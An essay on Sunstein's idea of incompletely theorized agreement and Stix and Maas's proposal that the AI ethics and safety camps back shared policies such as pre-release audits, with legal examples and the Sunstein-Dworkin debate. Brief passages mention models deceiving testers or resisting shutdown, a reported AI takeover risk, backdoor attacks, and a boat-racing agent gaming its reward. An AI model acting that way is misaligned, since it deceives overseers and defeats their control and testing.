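# Incompletely Theorized Agreement as a Basis for Joint AI Policy

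## The two camps in AI policy and the 2021 proposal

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on what to do among people whose deeper reasons differ. The parties may share a modest reason or two, but they leave their larger disagreement unresolved. The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it to explain how judges with opposed philosophies still decide cases together. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed the same approach for two groups working on AI policy that both wanted firmer rules for AI but disagreed about which dangers matter most.

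The ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who give priority to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. They typically worry about cases like an employer using screening software that marks down women, where the women rejected never learn why, and they demand remedies such as a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. The safety camp gives priority to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Someone in this camp might worry that a company will train a model that deceives its testers, and might ask for a law that lets the government halt the training.

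The two camps write about different problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 research papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from the safety literature. Injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions appear almost only in the ethics half, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) appear almost only in the safety half. By its count, 95.4% of the papers do not engage substantively with the other field, and three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to safety research.

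Most papers in the collection are silent about the other field rather than hostile to it. A paper about deleting data from a trained model, for example, has no special reason to discuss hiring. Only 32 papers, 26 of them on the ethics side, try to discredit the other field. A language model sorted the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then checked every paper it hadn't classified as silent and 100 of those it had.

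Researchers are harder to sort into camps than papers are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Yet they classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers in the set as "mixed", because these authors had drawn on both camps' vocabularies.

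The two numbers are compatible because the first, 83.1%, seems to cover only the half of the field that belongs wholly to one camp or the other. Roytburg and Miller's separate rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if the count includes only pairs drawn from that half. Random pairing within it would have produced about 50%. Roytburg and Miller probably overcount the other half, the mixed authors, because they scored papers by keywords, and one ethics keyword in an otherwise pure safety record is enough to make an author mixed. Even with a generous correction for this, many researchers belong to both camps, and plenty of people in AI policy belong to neither, such as copyright lawyers or officials whose main concern is competition with China.

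### Near-term and long-term

Around 2020, writers usually described this split as one between the ethics camp's "near-term" concerns and the safety camp's "long-term" ones. The labels made sense because biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and crashes of self-driving cars all involved technology that people were already using or testing. The safety camp's arguments were about machines at least as capable as humans, which nobody had built and which most researchers thought were decades away.

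In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed how others had described this divide. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, sorted people into "presentists" and "futurists", while Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities". Prunkl and Whittlestone also found some hostility between the two sides. People on the near-term side called the long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the long-term side held that their own subject mattered far more than anything else.

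Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the two labels conflate four dimensions on which views vary. These are capabilities (present systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (immediate effects on society or effects far in the future), certainty (well-understood problems or speculative ones) and extremity (problems of every size or mainly the very large ones). Each is a spectrum, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on the others.

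This matters because some questions don't fit neatly under either label. An algorithm in use today may entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, which makes it a present capability with a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such cases. Some of the motives behind the camps are also unrelated to timing. Someone who believes in helping the worst off first is likely to work on AI and social justice whatever she thinks about the future of the technology.

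The labels also led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not need it to be soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the underlying disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

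### What Stix and Maas proposed

Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside advisers, while working on a doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology. Matthijs Maas was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Their paper appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2021. They accepted the four dimensions but still referred to a near-term and a long-term community, reasoning that a perceived split can become real.

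Stix and Maas claimed that members of the two camps could work together for particular policies that both want, without first agreeing on which risks should take priority. They thought this made sense where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They sketched four policy areas, including norms for publishing AI research and the regulation of military AI. They denied asking the camps to "fully merge or ignore differences", writing that some projects would matter to only one camp and that variety is generally good for a research field.

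A rule on outside audits shows how such an agreement would work. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that bars companies from releasing a large AI model until an independent auditor has tested it. A civil rights lawyer supports the law because landlords and employers will use the model to screen people, and she wants it checked for discrimination before anyone is wrongly denied housing or work. A safety researcher supports it because he wants someone to check whether the model can deceive its testers or resist being switched off. Although she finds his scenario speculative and he thinks her problem is real but smaller, both can testify for the bill without resolving that disagreement.

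If a legislator asks the two camps for a common reason, they can say that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. This is a low-level principle, meaning a modest reason close to the case at hand, and it does not settle which harm is worse. The agreement is incompletely theorized because nobody has supplied a high-level theory, a general account of what is right or most dangerous, that would justify the rule.

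The example is close to what both camps work on. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Stix and Maas list auditing systems as a possible joint topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work in both literatures on ways to check AI systems from outside or before use. Ethics researchers have worked on tests for bias and standard documentation for datasets and models. Safety researchers have worked on frameworks for assessing risk and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

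Joint work on public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reporting, is rarer than the two camps' shared interest in it would suggest. Among papers that try to bring the fields together, 13 of 38 from the safety side address the theme, compared with 1 of 21 from the ethics side. Ethics papers that attack the safety camp's outlook address it more often (7 of 26). These numbers are small and come from academic papers rather than lobbying, but they suggest that shared interest in a policy does not by itself lead to joint work on it.

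### What happened to the labels

Stix and Maas wrote that a number of AI researchers expected "high-level machine intelligence" within five decades, citing *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave, on average, a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance of this happening within nine. The estimate depended on how the question was put. When the survey asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the 50% mark moved out to 122 years. Still, someone reading Stix and Maas in 2021 could reasonably have seen the safety camp's worries as a matter for later.

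That has become hard to do. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and that a person who tried to stop them would get about as far as one who tried to stop the US military. Calling the risk high is not the same as predicting a takeover. The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's figure for the coming year.

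Like Christiano, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect fast change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development, AI will probably be so good at AI research that a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI.

Other forecasters expect much later dates. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 50%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and practised forecasters about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median answer was 2050. These groups were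 forecasting somewhat different things, and wording affects the answers a great deal, but definitions alone can't explain a gap of two decades.

The question of when is therefore still open, but the labels no longer match the camps. Three years is not the long term in lawmaking, since the European Union's AI Act took longer than that to get from proposal to entry into force. The ethics camp's "near-term" concerns have also been around long enough that the name understates them.

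The dispute is now more about which harms deserve attention and who should hold power than about timing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a struggle over scarce resources, including public awareness and funding, though they add that the split often stands in for an older argument about whether present harms or more distant dangers should come first. But the complaints that Roytburg and Miller record are mostly about priority. The ethics camp makes what they call the distraction argument, that a focus on improbable catastrophes takes talent and money away from people whom AI is hurting now, many of them in marginalised groups. This argument's force depends much more on how likely the catastrophe is than on when it would happen. The other camp complains that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

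The dispute about power is clearest over open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Safety researchers tend to study these models as a source of misuse, which is a reason to restrict or stage their release. Ethics researchers are more likely to ask who controls AI and who can afford it, and on that view open weights protect against a few companies that might change their terms at any time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the central disagreement here is over how much centralized control is justified. Roytburg and Miller similarly write that the safety camp treats alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values, as a problem of control, while the ethics camp treats it as a problem of justice.

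In 2021, Stix and Maas thought the most important source of division was practical doubt about whether policies written today could be useful for systems that might be decades away. That doubt has largely gone for anyone who accepts the shorter forecasts. But the camps still disagree about power, and this affects the details of policies they both support. For example, the lawyer and the safety researcher can both want an auditor to test a model before release but disagree about whether the company should be free to publish the weights of a model that passes.

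## Sunstein's theory of agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas took their approach from *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, which Sunstein published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1995. He had in mind judges who disagree about basic moral principles. One judge may believe that the law should make people as well off as possible overall, and another that it should protect each person's rights even when everyone else would gain from violating them. They still have to decide whether a landlord must pay a tenant who fell through a rotten stair, and they usually agree.

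The observation is much older than the article. Sunstein began *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the lectures from which the article grew, with a passage by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought happiness was too complex and indefinite to pursue except through "secondary ends", and that people who "differ in their ultimate standard" often agree on these ends. Sunstein drew on this to advise judges to settle most cases on modest grounds, without trying to decide the ultimate standard.

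For Sunstein, a completely theorized judgment would need a general theory and every step from that theory to the decision. Hardly anyone can supply all of this on any subject, and groups almost never can. Most agreements are therefore incomplete, and Sunstein sorted them by which part is missing.

### Where an agreement can be incomplete

People may agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Many people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Constitutions contain many such agreements, because drafters who could never settle on a list of permitted and forbidden speech can still promise "freedom of speech". The promise is useful because it states an aim and lets later generations work out the details, but it can also hide a serious dispute from the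 people who signed it.

People can agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the reasons for it and how it applies to particular cases. Sunstein's example is the rule that a government may not restrict speech unless the speech creates a clear and present danger. Some people defend the rule because of the benefits of open debate, and others because of the rights of the speaker. Supporters may also disagree about whether the rule protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan, even if they defend the rule for the same reason.

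Sunstein was mainly interested in agreements where the parties accept the same outcome in a particular case and the same low-level principle to account for it, while their high-level theories conflict or never come up. The civil rights lawyer and the safety researcher who both support the audit law agree in this way.

Sunstein stressed that "low-level" is a relative term, like "big" or "old". The clear-and-present-danger rule is more abstract than the claim that a group of Nazis may march through Skokie, Illinois, but more particular than "freedom of speech". Freedom of speech is in turn less abstract than personal autonomy, an ideal people use to justify it. Sunstein offered no formula for separating low-level principles from high-level theories. His examples of high-level theories were utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and he counted most ordinary legal doctrine as low-level because it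 is compatible with more than one such theory. In practice, a principle is low-level enough if everyone who needs to agree can accept it, so the same principle might qualify in one group but not in another.

### Depth, width and conceptual descent

Sunstein also distinguishes a judgment's depth from its width. A judgment is deep if it rests on a foundational account of what is right or good, and shallow if it doesn't. ("Deep" reasons are the same as "high-level" theories.) A judgment is wide if it settles many other cases. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is wide because it covers every driver on the road, but shallow because nobody needs a theory of liberty to accept it. If a court excuses a driver who was rushing a dying passenger to hospital, without ruling on other emergencies, its decision is narrow and shallow. Sunstein later argued for this style of judging, which he called "minimalism".

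In conceptual descent, people who disagree about a general question look for a more particular one on which they can agree. For example, three judges with incompatible theories of equality may all conclude that a city cannot dismiss a female teacher for getting married when it keeps married men on its staff. In conceptual ascent, people move to more general questions to explain an agreement they already have or to correct one that looks wrong.

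Moving from general principles to particular cases can make agreement harder. On abortion, for example, people agree about the general principle but disagree about the particular case. Sunstein claims that the opposite pattern, agreement on cases despite disagreement on principles, is common enough in law for judges to rely on it.

If people descend far enough from general principles to particulars, they are left with a result and no stated reasons. Any reason is more general than the result it supports, because it would apply to other cases, so people who cannot agree on even a modest reason may still agree on a result. American juries return verdicts without explaining them, and negotiators often settle without recording why. Sunstein set this limiting case aside. He was writing mainly about judges, whose decisions guide later courts, and a result without reasons gives those courts very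 little to follow.

### Prison sentences, endangered species and human rights

One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission. Congress created it in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges, who had been giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The law named several aims of punishment, including just deserts and deterrence, but did not rank them. The commission's seven members could not agree on a ranking either.

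The choice of aim greatly affects how a commissioner sets sentence lengths. One who believed in just deserts would rank crimes by how blameworthy they are and match sentences to the ranking, while one who believed in deterrence would ask how many crimes an extra month in prison prevents. Both methods had practical problems. Stephen Breyer, who sat on the commission and later on the Supreme Court, remarked that if you ask your friends to rank crimes by seriousness, their lists will not match. Nobody had good enough data to say how many crimes an extra month prevents.

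The commission started instead from the sentences that judges had been giving. Its staff analysed about 10,000 reports on convicted offenders, estimated the average sentence for the typical version of each crime, and used those averages as a baseline. The commissioners then changed some of them where they saw a reason to. For example, they punished some white-collar crimes more severely because judges had often given those offenders only probation. The guidelines took effect in 1987 and bound federal judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005.

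Commissioners with opposed theories could all accept average past sentences as a baseline. One could regard them as the pooled judgment of many courts about what offenders deserve, and another as a tolerable level of deterrence until better evidence came in. But if judges had been too harsh on some group of offenders, the baseline carried that harshness into the guidelines. Starting from past practice lets people with different theories begin work, but it also means that anyone who wants to depart from that practice has to argue for the change.

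Sunstein gives a simpler example about endangered species. Some people want to protect a rare plant because they think humans have duties to nature itself. Others worry about the stability of the ecosystem, and still others want to keep the plant in case it yields a medicine. All of them can support a law against destroying its habitat without giving anything up.

A law of this kind can survive even a case in which its supporters' reasons favor different outcomes. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 passed Congress almost unanimously. Five years later the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Act stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened the snail darter, a small fish with no known economic use. A supporter who valued species mainly as sources of medicine might well have preferred the dam. The Court ruled for the fish by six votes to three, and the majority did not need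 a theory of why species matter, because the Act's wording forbade the project. But the coalition behind the law could not hold all its members to that result, and Congress exempted the dam in 1979.

Sunstein's 2007 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, discusses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. While the United Nations was preparing the Declaration in 1947, its cultural agency, UNESCO, asked thinkers from many countries for their views on human rights. The organizers found the lists of rights surprisingly similar, given that the contributors included liberals, socialists and followers of several religions. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that a participant told an astonished visitor that they agreed about the rights "on condition no one asks us why".

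Maritain's line is now the standard illustration of Sunstein's idea, but it illustrates only part of it. The governments that voted for the Declaration in 1948 agreed on general principles, such as the rights to free expression and to work, but disagreed about the foundations of those principles and what they required at home. Eight countries abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, among other things. Sunstein thought agreement on abstractions was typical of writing constitutions, while judges applying a constitution more often agree on particulars.

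### Why judges might leave theory out

The obvious argument for incompletely theorized agreements is that they let people reach a decision when they disagree about the underlying theory. A court of nine judges cannot wait to decide a case until its members agree on moral philosophy. People also need settled rules about contracts and property to get on with their lives, and they can have those rules without agreeing on what makes a contract binding.

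Sunstein thought that these agreements also express respect, because they let people avoid attacking each other's deepest commitments when a narrower reason is enough. For example, a judge who rules against a religious school in a dispute about building permits can cite the lack of a fire exit without declaring that religion has no special value.

Sunstein argued that when a court decides on modest grounds, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". They can obey the ruling without renouncing their ideals, and they can hope to win next time. If a court declared that utilitarianism is the basis of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, anyone who rejects utilitarianism would have lost every future tort case in advance. Sunstein's argument is persuasive for many ordinary disputes, but less so when people care about the outcome itself, as when a court denies a woman an abortion.

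Sunstein also argued that incomplete theories leave room for moral change. A full theory of equality worked out in 1900 would have included the prejudices of the time. American judges had no such theory, so lawyers could later argue that discrimination against women resembles racial discrimination in the ways that matter, and judges could accept the analogy without first revising a whole system.

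The campaign against segregated schools supports Sunstein's theory up to a point. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri could not send a Black law student out of state instead of giving him a place in Missouri. In 1950 it found that Texas's separate law school for Black students was inferior to the white one. Both rulings were based on the inequality of what the state had offered, which a judge could recognise without condemning segregation itself. The Court did not hold that separate public schools are inherently unequal until Brown v. Board of Education in 1954. The earlier, narrower rulings helped it reach that decision. But the lawyers who brought the cases had a broad principle in mind throughout, and the narrow rulings alone would have left segregation in place wherever a state spent enough on its separate schools for Black students.

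Two further reasons come from the job of judging. Judges have limited time and most have no training in philosophy, so they are poorly placed to develop complete theories. They also have to follow precedents, earlier decisions that bind later courts. A judge must usually work with a precedent she dislikes, whereas a philosopher building a theory of justice may discard any belief that doesn't fit. Precedents written by many judges over two centuries are unlikely to fit one theory, and a judge determined to apply a single theory would have to treat many of them as mistakes.

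### Overlapping consensus, compromise and vote trading

Sunstein's idea closely resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how Catholics, Muslims, atheists and others could support the same just constitution over many generations. He answered that they could all accept the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic may accept freedom of conscience because she believes God wants people to worship freely, and an atheist may accept it because he believes there is no God to worship.

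In both accounts, people agree for different reasons. Rawls thought that when citizens disagree sharply about particular institutions, they should turn to more abstract ideas, such as society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. Sunstein looked for agreement at a more concrete level. Rawls also needed much more of it. His consensus covers a whole conception of justice, including basic rights and how far inequality may go, whereas Sunstein's judges need to agree only on the case before them and a reason or two. The accounts can work together, because judges who argue about a particular car search already accept an abstract right against unreasonable searches.

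A compromise differs from an incompletely theorized agreement because each party gets less than it wanted. If one legislator wants a minimum wage of $20 and another wants $12, they may settle on $16, though neither thinks that figure is right. The people who want to protect the rare plant have three different reasons, but they all believe that protecting it is right, and each would choose the same law if she could write it alone.

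Real agreements often combine compromise with a shared view of the right outcome. In the title of his 1988 article on the sentencing guidelines, Breyer referred to "the Key Compromises Upon Which They Rest". A commissioner who wanted sentences based purely on deterrence might have accepted past averages partly because he thought them sensible and partly because he couldn't get four votes for anything else. The commission's work illustrates how people act without a shared theory, but it isn't a pure example of people who all wanted the same thing.

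Vote trading differs even more from incompletely theorized agreement. A legislator may vote for a dam in a colleague's district because he has promised to vote for a bridge in hers. She need not think the dam is worth building, and she loses her reason to support it if he breaks his promise. In an incompletely theorized agreement, each party has its own reason to back the measure itself, so the agreement depends less on trust and each party can honestly tell the public why it supports the measure.

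### Dworkin's case for theory

The most prominent opponent of Sunstein's advice was the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He held that a judge deciding what the law is must find an answer that fits earlier decisions and statutes and justifies them by the principle that shows them in the best moral light. He called this ideal integrity.

Sunstein explained the method with a case in *Virtues and Verdicts*, his review of Dworkin's *Justice in Robes* (2006) for The New Republic. Suppose a dying patient claims a constitutional right to a doctor's help in ending her life. The Constitution forbids states to take away "liberty" without due process of law, but that does little to settle her claim. Earlier decisions protect some very private choices, such as living with members of one's family. Dworkin's judge asks which principle best explains why those choices deserve protection. If the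 principle is that people may make the most personal decisions about their own lives, it seems to protect the patient's choice too.

Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited learning and patience, who could do this perfectly. To decide one injury claim, Hercules would read all of tort law, then contract law and regulation, because a principle that looks sound in one field may conflict with decisions in another. He would also need a theory of why past decisions deserve respect, and how much.

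Dworkin knew that no human judge works like this. *In Praise of Theory* (*Arizona State Law Journal*, 1997) contrasts Hercules, who reasons from the outside in by building the great theory first, with ordinary judges, who reason from the inside out. They start with the case and look for wider justification only when they need it. Dworkin argued that they cannot know in advance when they will need it, because a principle that seems to decide the case may turn out to conflict with another that the judge also accepts. In what he called justificatory ascent, the judge then has to move to a more general level to see which principle should give way.

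Dworkin extended this objection to reasoning by analogy, which Sunstein regards as the ordinary way for judges to proceed without theory. Dworkin argued that "analogies without principles are blind". Someone could compare an early abortion to killing a baby, removing an appendix or destroying a work of art, he wrote, and each comparison would be apt in some respects. A judge can't choose between them just by examining them more closely, so she needs a principle that identifies which similarity counts.

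Sunstein answered in the same volume of the journal with *From Theory to Practice* (1997). The quarrel had begun by 1996, when he reviewed Dworkin's *Freedom's Law* in The New Republic. In that review, *Earl Warren Is Dead*, he complained that although Dworkin also invites elected officials to read the Constitution morally, he gives judges the last word.

In his later review of Dworkin's *Justice in Robes*, Sunstein agrees that judges must both fit and justify past decisions, and that nobody can defend a method of interpretation without a moral or political argument. But he denies that judges should therefore enforce their own best moral theories. If judges are bad at moral theory and know it, they might choose a method that keeps their moral judgments out of particular cases as far as possible, because that method best fits and justifies American practice. Dworkin's own standard could therefore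 support judges doing less of the moral theorizing he recommends.

To show that the danger is real, Sunstein lists eight cases in which the Supreme Court struck down laws, including limits on working hours, minimum wages and controls on campaign spending. He expects Dworkin would reject most of those rulings on moral grounds. The list shows that justices make moral mistakes, but not that they make fewer when they hold back. The Court has also gone badly wrong by leaving laws in place, as in Plessy v. Ferguson in 1896, when it upheld a Louisiana law that segregated railway carriages.

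### When does a judge need theory?

Sunstein and Dworkin hardly disagree about ordinary cases. The reviewer of *Justice in Robes* for The New York Review of Books observes that Dworkin accepts that, in practice, working judges can get by with much less theory than Hercules. But the reviewer adds that some cases challenge a doctrine or a long-accepted precedent so directly that judges must ask what their everyday reasoning is shorthand for.

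The same review describes a case just beyond the ordinary. An earlier court has ruled that judges must not assume a child is better off with its mother, and must weigh the claims of the particular mother and father. Now a mother is divorcing her second husband, the child's father is dead, and the stepfather wants custody. To determine whether the earlier ruling protects him too, the judge has to decide what was important about the earlier case, which is a value judgment. The reviewer is right that no "mysterious intuition of analogy" will answer the question.

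The principle need not be a very high-level one, though. The judge might decide that what matters is who has been raising the child. A colleague who wants to maximise the child's welfare could accept that, and so could one who thinks the bond between a child and the person who brought her up matters morally in its own right. Dworkin's argument proves that analogies need principles, but to refute Sunstein it would have to prove that they need high-level ones. The custody case suggests that a principle one step above the particular case is often enough.

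A harder case for Sunstein's approach, which Dworkin used several times, involves a drug that women took to prevent miscarriage. The drug turned out to cause cancer, and its makers kept selling it after they knew. Because many companies had made it, the victims could not prove whose pills had harmed them, so the California courts made the companies pay in proportion to their market shares. Dworkin defended this result by citing a principle already present in the law, that those who profit from a risky business should bear some of its costs. An economist who wants companies to take proper care can accept this principle, and so can a moralist who thinks it unfair for victims to bear the loss alone.

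But the companies also had a principle, just as modest and much better established, that nobody should pay for harm he has not been shown to have caused. When two low-level principles conflict, neither determines which should yield. The judge might look for another modest consideration, for instance that the companies' conduct was why anyone needed compensation and that the victims had done nothing wrong. If none of these persuades her colleagues, she has to ask what compensation is for. This is the ascent Dworkin described, and he is right here that a judge can't rule it out beforehand.

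Abortion is harder still, because the rival analogies depend on the moral status of the fetus, and no modest principle about that appeals to both sides. Sunstein's judge could decline to settle the question and let legislatures decide. But she would still need some theory of why elected officials should decide such matters, and the woman who wants an abortion will live with the result either way. Sunstein can still say that a judge who doubts her own moral judgment may find a theory about who should decide easier to defend than a theory about when life begins to matter.

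The Supreme Court decided the case of the dying patient in 1997. All nine justices rejected a general right to a doctor's help in suicide, but they gave different reasons. Sandra Day O'Connor, for example, emphasised that dying patients could already obtain drugs to relieve their pain, even in doses that might hasten death. Dworkin thought the result was wrong. Before the ruling, he had joined Rawls and four other philosophers in a brief that urged the Court to recognise the right. One of the others was Robert Nozick, who had attacked Rawls's theory of justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The six had no common theory, but they agreed that people have a right to make the most personal choices for themselves.

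Neither agreement shows who was right about assisted suicide, and anyone who believed, with Dworkin, that the justices had missed the better principle could still reject their unanimous result. The philosophers' brief does show that people can argue at a fairly high level of abstraction without sharing a foundation, so there is a middle ground between Hercules and a judge who looks only at the facts before her.

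Predictability favours Sunstein more clearly. The law has to let people know where they stand, but Dworkin's method makes the answer in a hard case depend on a moral theory that each judge constructs for herself. The New York Review's critic, who is sympathetic to Dworkin in most other respects, concedes that litigants could not tell whose moral views would decide their case. The legal philosopher Leiter (2013) argues that if the law is whatever follows from the best justification of the whole legal system, nobody may have found that justification yet, in which case nobody knows what the law is. When judges with different theories agree on low-level principles, it matters less which judge hears the case. Very narrow rulings remove some of this advantage, since a company planning for the next ten years learns little from a decision about one set of facts.

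Part of the dispute also comes from confusing what a judge thinks with what a court publishes. Most of Sunstein's reasons concern the published opinion. If the written reasons are modest, the losing side can keep its ideals and judges with other theories can sign. A judge could reason as thoroughly as Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, and still publish a modest opinion. Only Sunstein's arguments from limited time and unreliable moral judgment give her reason to stop thinking sooner. Dworkin was mainly concerned with what each judge must be prepared to think through before she can honestly say that her decision is right. His argument on that question is strong whenever two accepted principles conflict, but weak when a single modest principle is enough to decide the case.

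### The limits Sunstein set himself

Sunstein described his position as a presumption against high-level theory rather than a taboo on it. Judges may turn to such theory when they can't decide a case well in any other way, or when a long series of decisions has made the larger principle clear and widely acceptable. The Supreme Court was in roughly this second position on segregated schools by 1954. High-level theory can also expose inconsistencies. A court may be treating two groups differently for no reason it is willing to state, and it will notice this only if it compares the cases at a more general level.

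He also accepted that an agreement may be unjust no matter how many people join it, and that outsiders with a theory sometimes see this first. The presumption was strongest for judges. He thought incompletely theorized agreements also matter in democratic discussion, but he left more room there for arguments from first principles.

The presumption that judges should prefer modest reasons needs a defence, and Sunstein conceded that the defence is theoretical. It depends on political theory about what courts are for and how far to trust them compared with legislatures. Someone who thinks judges are a minority's best protection against a hostile majority will want them to announce strong principles more often than Sunstein does. Sunstein could reply that people with different political theories may each find their own reasons to favour judicial modesty, so the case for incompletely theorized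 agreements is partly an incompletely theorized agreement too, but this reply helps only with people who already favour modesty.

According to Gargarella's 2023 review, *Back to the sources*, Sunstein's 2023 book *How to Interpret the Constitution* uses reflective equilibrium, a method he takes from Rawls, to choose between theories of interpretation. According to the first part of the review, the method begins with "fixed points", convictions so secure that a theory which contradicts them must be wrong. In ethics, one fixed point is that slavery is unacceptable. In American constitutional law, Sunstein's fixed points include the correctness of Brown v. Board of Education, so he rejects any theory under which the Court should have left schools segregated.

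A judge who follows this method starts from particular decisions that nearly everyone accepts and uses them to choose a general theory. Sunstein recommended such low-level agreements in 1995 as a way to avoid theory, but here they become the evidence for choosing one. The method works best where people firmly agree on the particular decisions. On abortion or assisted suicide, where they don't, each side will start from different decisions and arrive at a different theory.

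## Moving the idea from courts to AI advocacy

Judges can end a dispute by voting on it. The people Stix and Maas were writing for do research, advise governments and campaign for laws, and whatever they agree among themselves has no legal force until a legislature or a company adopts it. Their argument therefore needs a claim about influence, which Sunstein's did not. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

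1. Both camps want public policy that makes companies and governments use AI responsibly.
2. Experts who campaign together influence policy more than experts who campaign in separate groups.
3. Influencing AI policy will become harder, so the time to do it is now.
4. The camps will not settle their main disagreements soon.
5. Some particular policies would serve both camps' purposes.
6. People can support a policy together without sharing their deeper reasons for it.

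Therefore the camps should find such policies and promote them jointly, while each keeps its own view of which risks matter most.

Stix and Maas treat the claim about campaigning together as a working assumption, supported by historical cases from other technologies. They give several reasons to act quickly. AI policy was young in 2021, so experts could still influence how officials thought about it, but those ideas would probably become harder to change as companies and agencies acquired a stake in them. The political mood might turn against regulation. Rival groups might also organise faster, and public discussion of AI was already shifting towards "arms races".

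The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these premises. A campaign takes staff and money, and a group might do better to spend them on a cause its partners don't care about. If the safety researcher spends a month on the audit law, he can't spend it on a law that lets the government halt a training run. So the argument also needs the premise that each camp gains more from the joint campaign than from the best work it could do alone. Stix and Maas partly address this by limiting their proposal to selected projects that benefit both camps, but a project can benefit a group without being the best use of its time.

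### Why the camps disagree

Stix and Maas offer an "indicative sketch" of why the camps differ, and suggest that interviews or opinion surveys would improve it. One reason is that people vary in how likely a danger must be before they support far-reaching action. Two officials might both put the chance that a new model causes a disaster at one in a hundred. One wants strict rules at once, because nobody would board an airliner with that chance of crashing. The other wants stronger evidence before she restricts a useful product. More data won't necessarily resolve their disagreement, since they already agree on the probability.

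People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets, and it never finished the race. One person may see this as a small, early version of the trouble we will have in getting advanced AI to do what its makers want, while another may see a badly written scoring rule that a programmer can quickly fix.

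Stix and Maas name values as a further source of disagreement but hardly discuss them. This is odd because their proposal comes from Sunstein, whose judges disagree almost entirely about values. Someone who values future generations as much as people alive today will give more weight to a small risk of extinction than someone who prioritizes the worst off, even if they agree on how likely extinction is.

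Stix and Maas focus mostly on practical doubts about how long today's problems and policies will last. If a safety researcher thinks far more capable systems will soon make biased hiring software irrelevant, he has little reason to work on it. They reply that present problems affect how well a society copes with later ones. They also expect surveillance, job automation and military AI to become more disruptive as the technology improves, and cite researchers who think that systems well short of human-level intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

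Stix and Maas thought that few people firmly doubted that laws written now could still be useful decades later. They pointed out that scandals often change policy. In Britain, for example, campaigners challenged an algorithm that sorted visa applications, and the government dropped it in 2020.

These practical doubts explain why someone in the safety camp might neglect present harms, but not why someone in the ethics camp would decline to work with safety researchers. She might decline because she distrusts their funders, and that distrust would remain even if every safety researcher became convinced that present harms matter in the long run.

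### The conditions and the expected benefits

Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorized agreement only when the practical problem is urgent and the disagreement is hard to resolve. They count a disagreement as hard to resolve if nothing is likely to settle it soon, or if the people involved lack the time to work through it. Sunstein was less restrictive, since his judges routinely decide ordinary cases on modest grounds, whether or not the cases are urgent.

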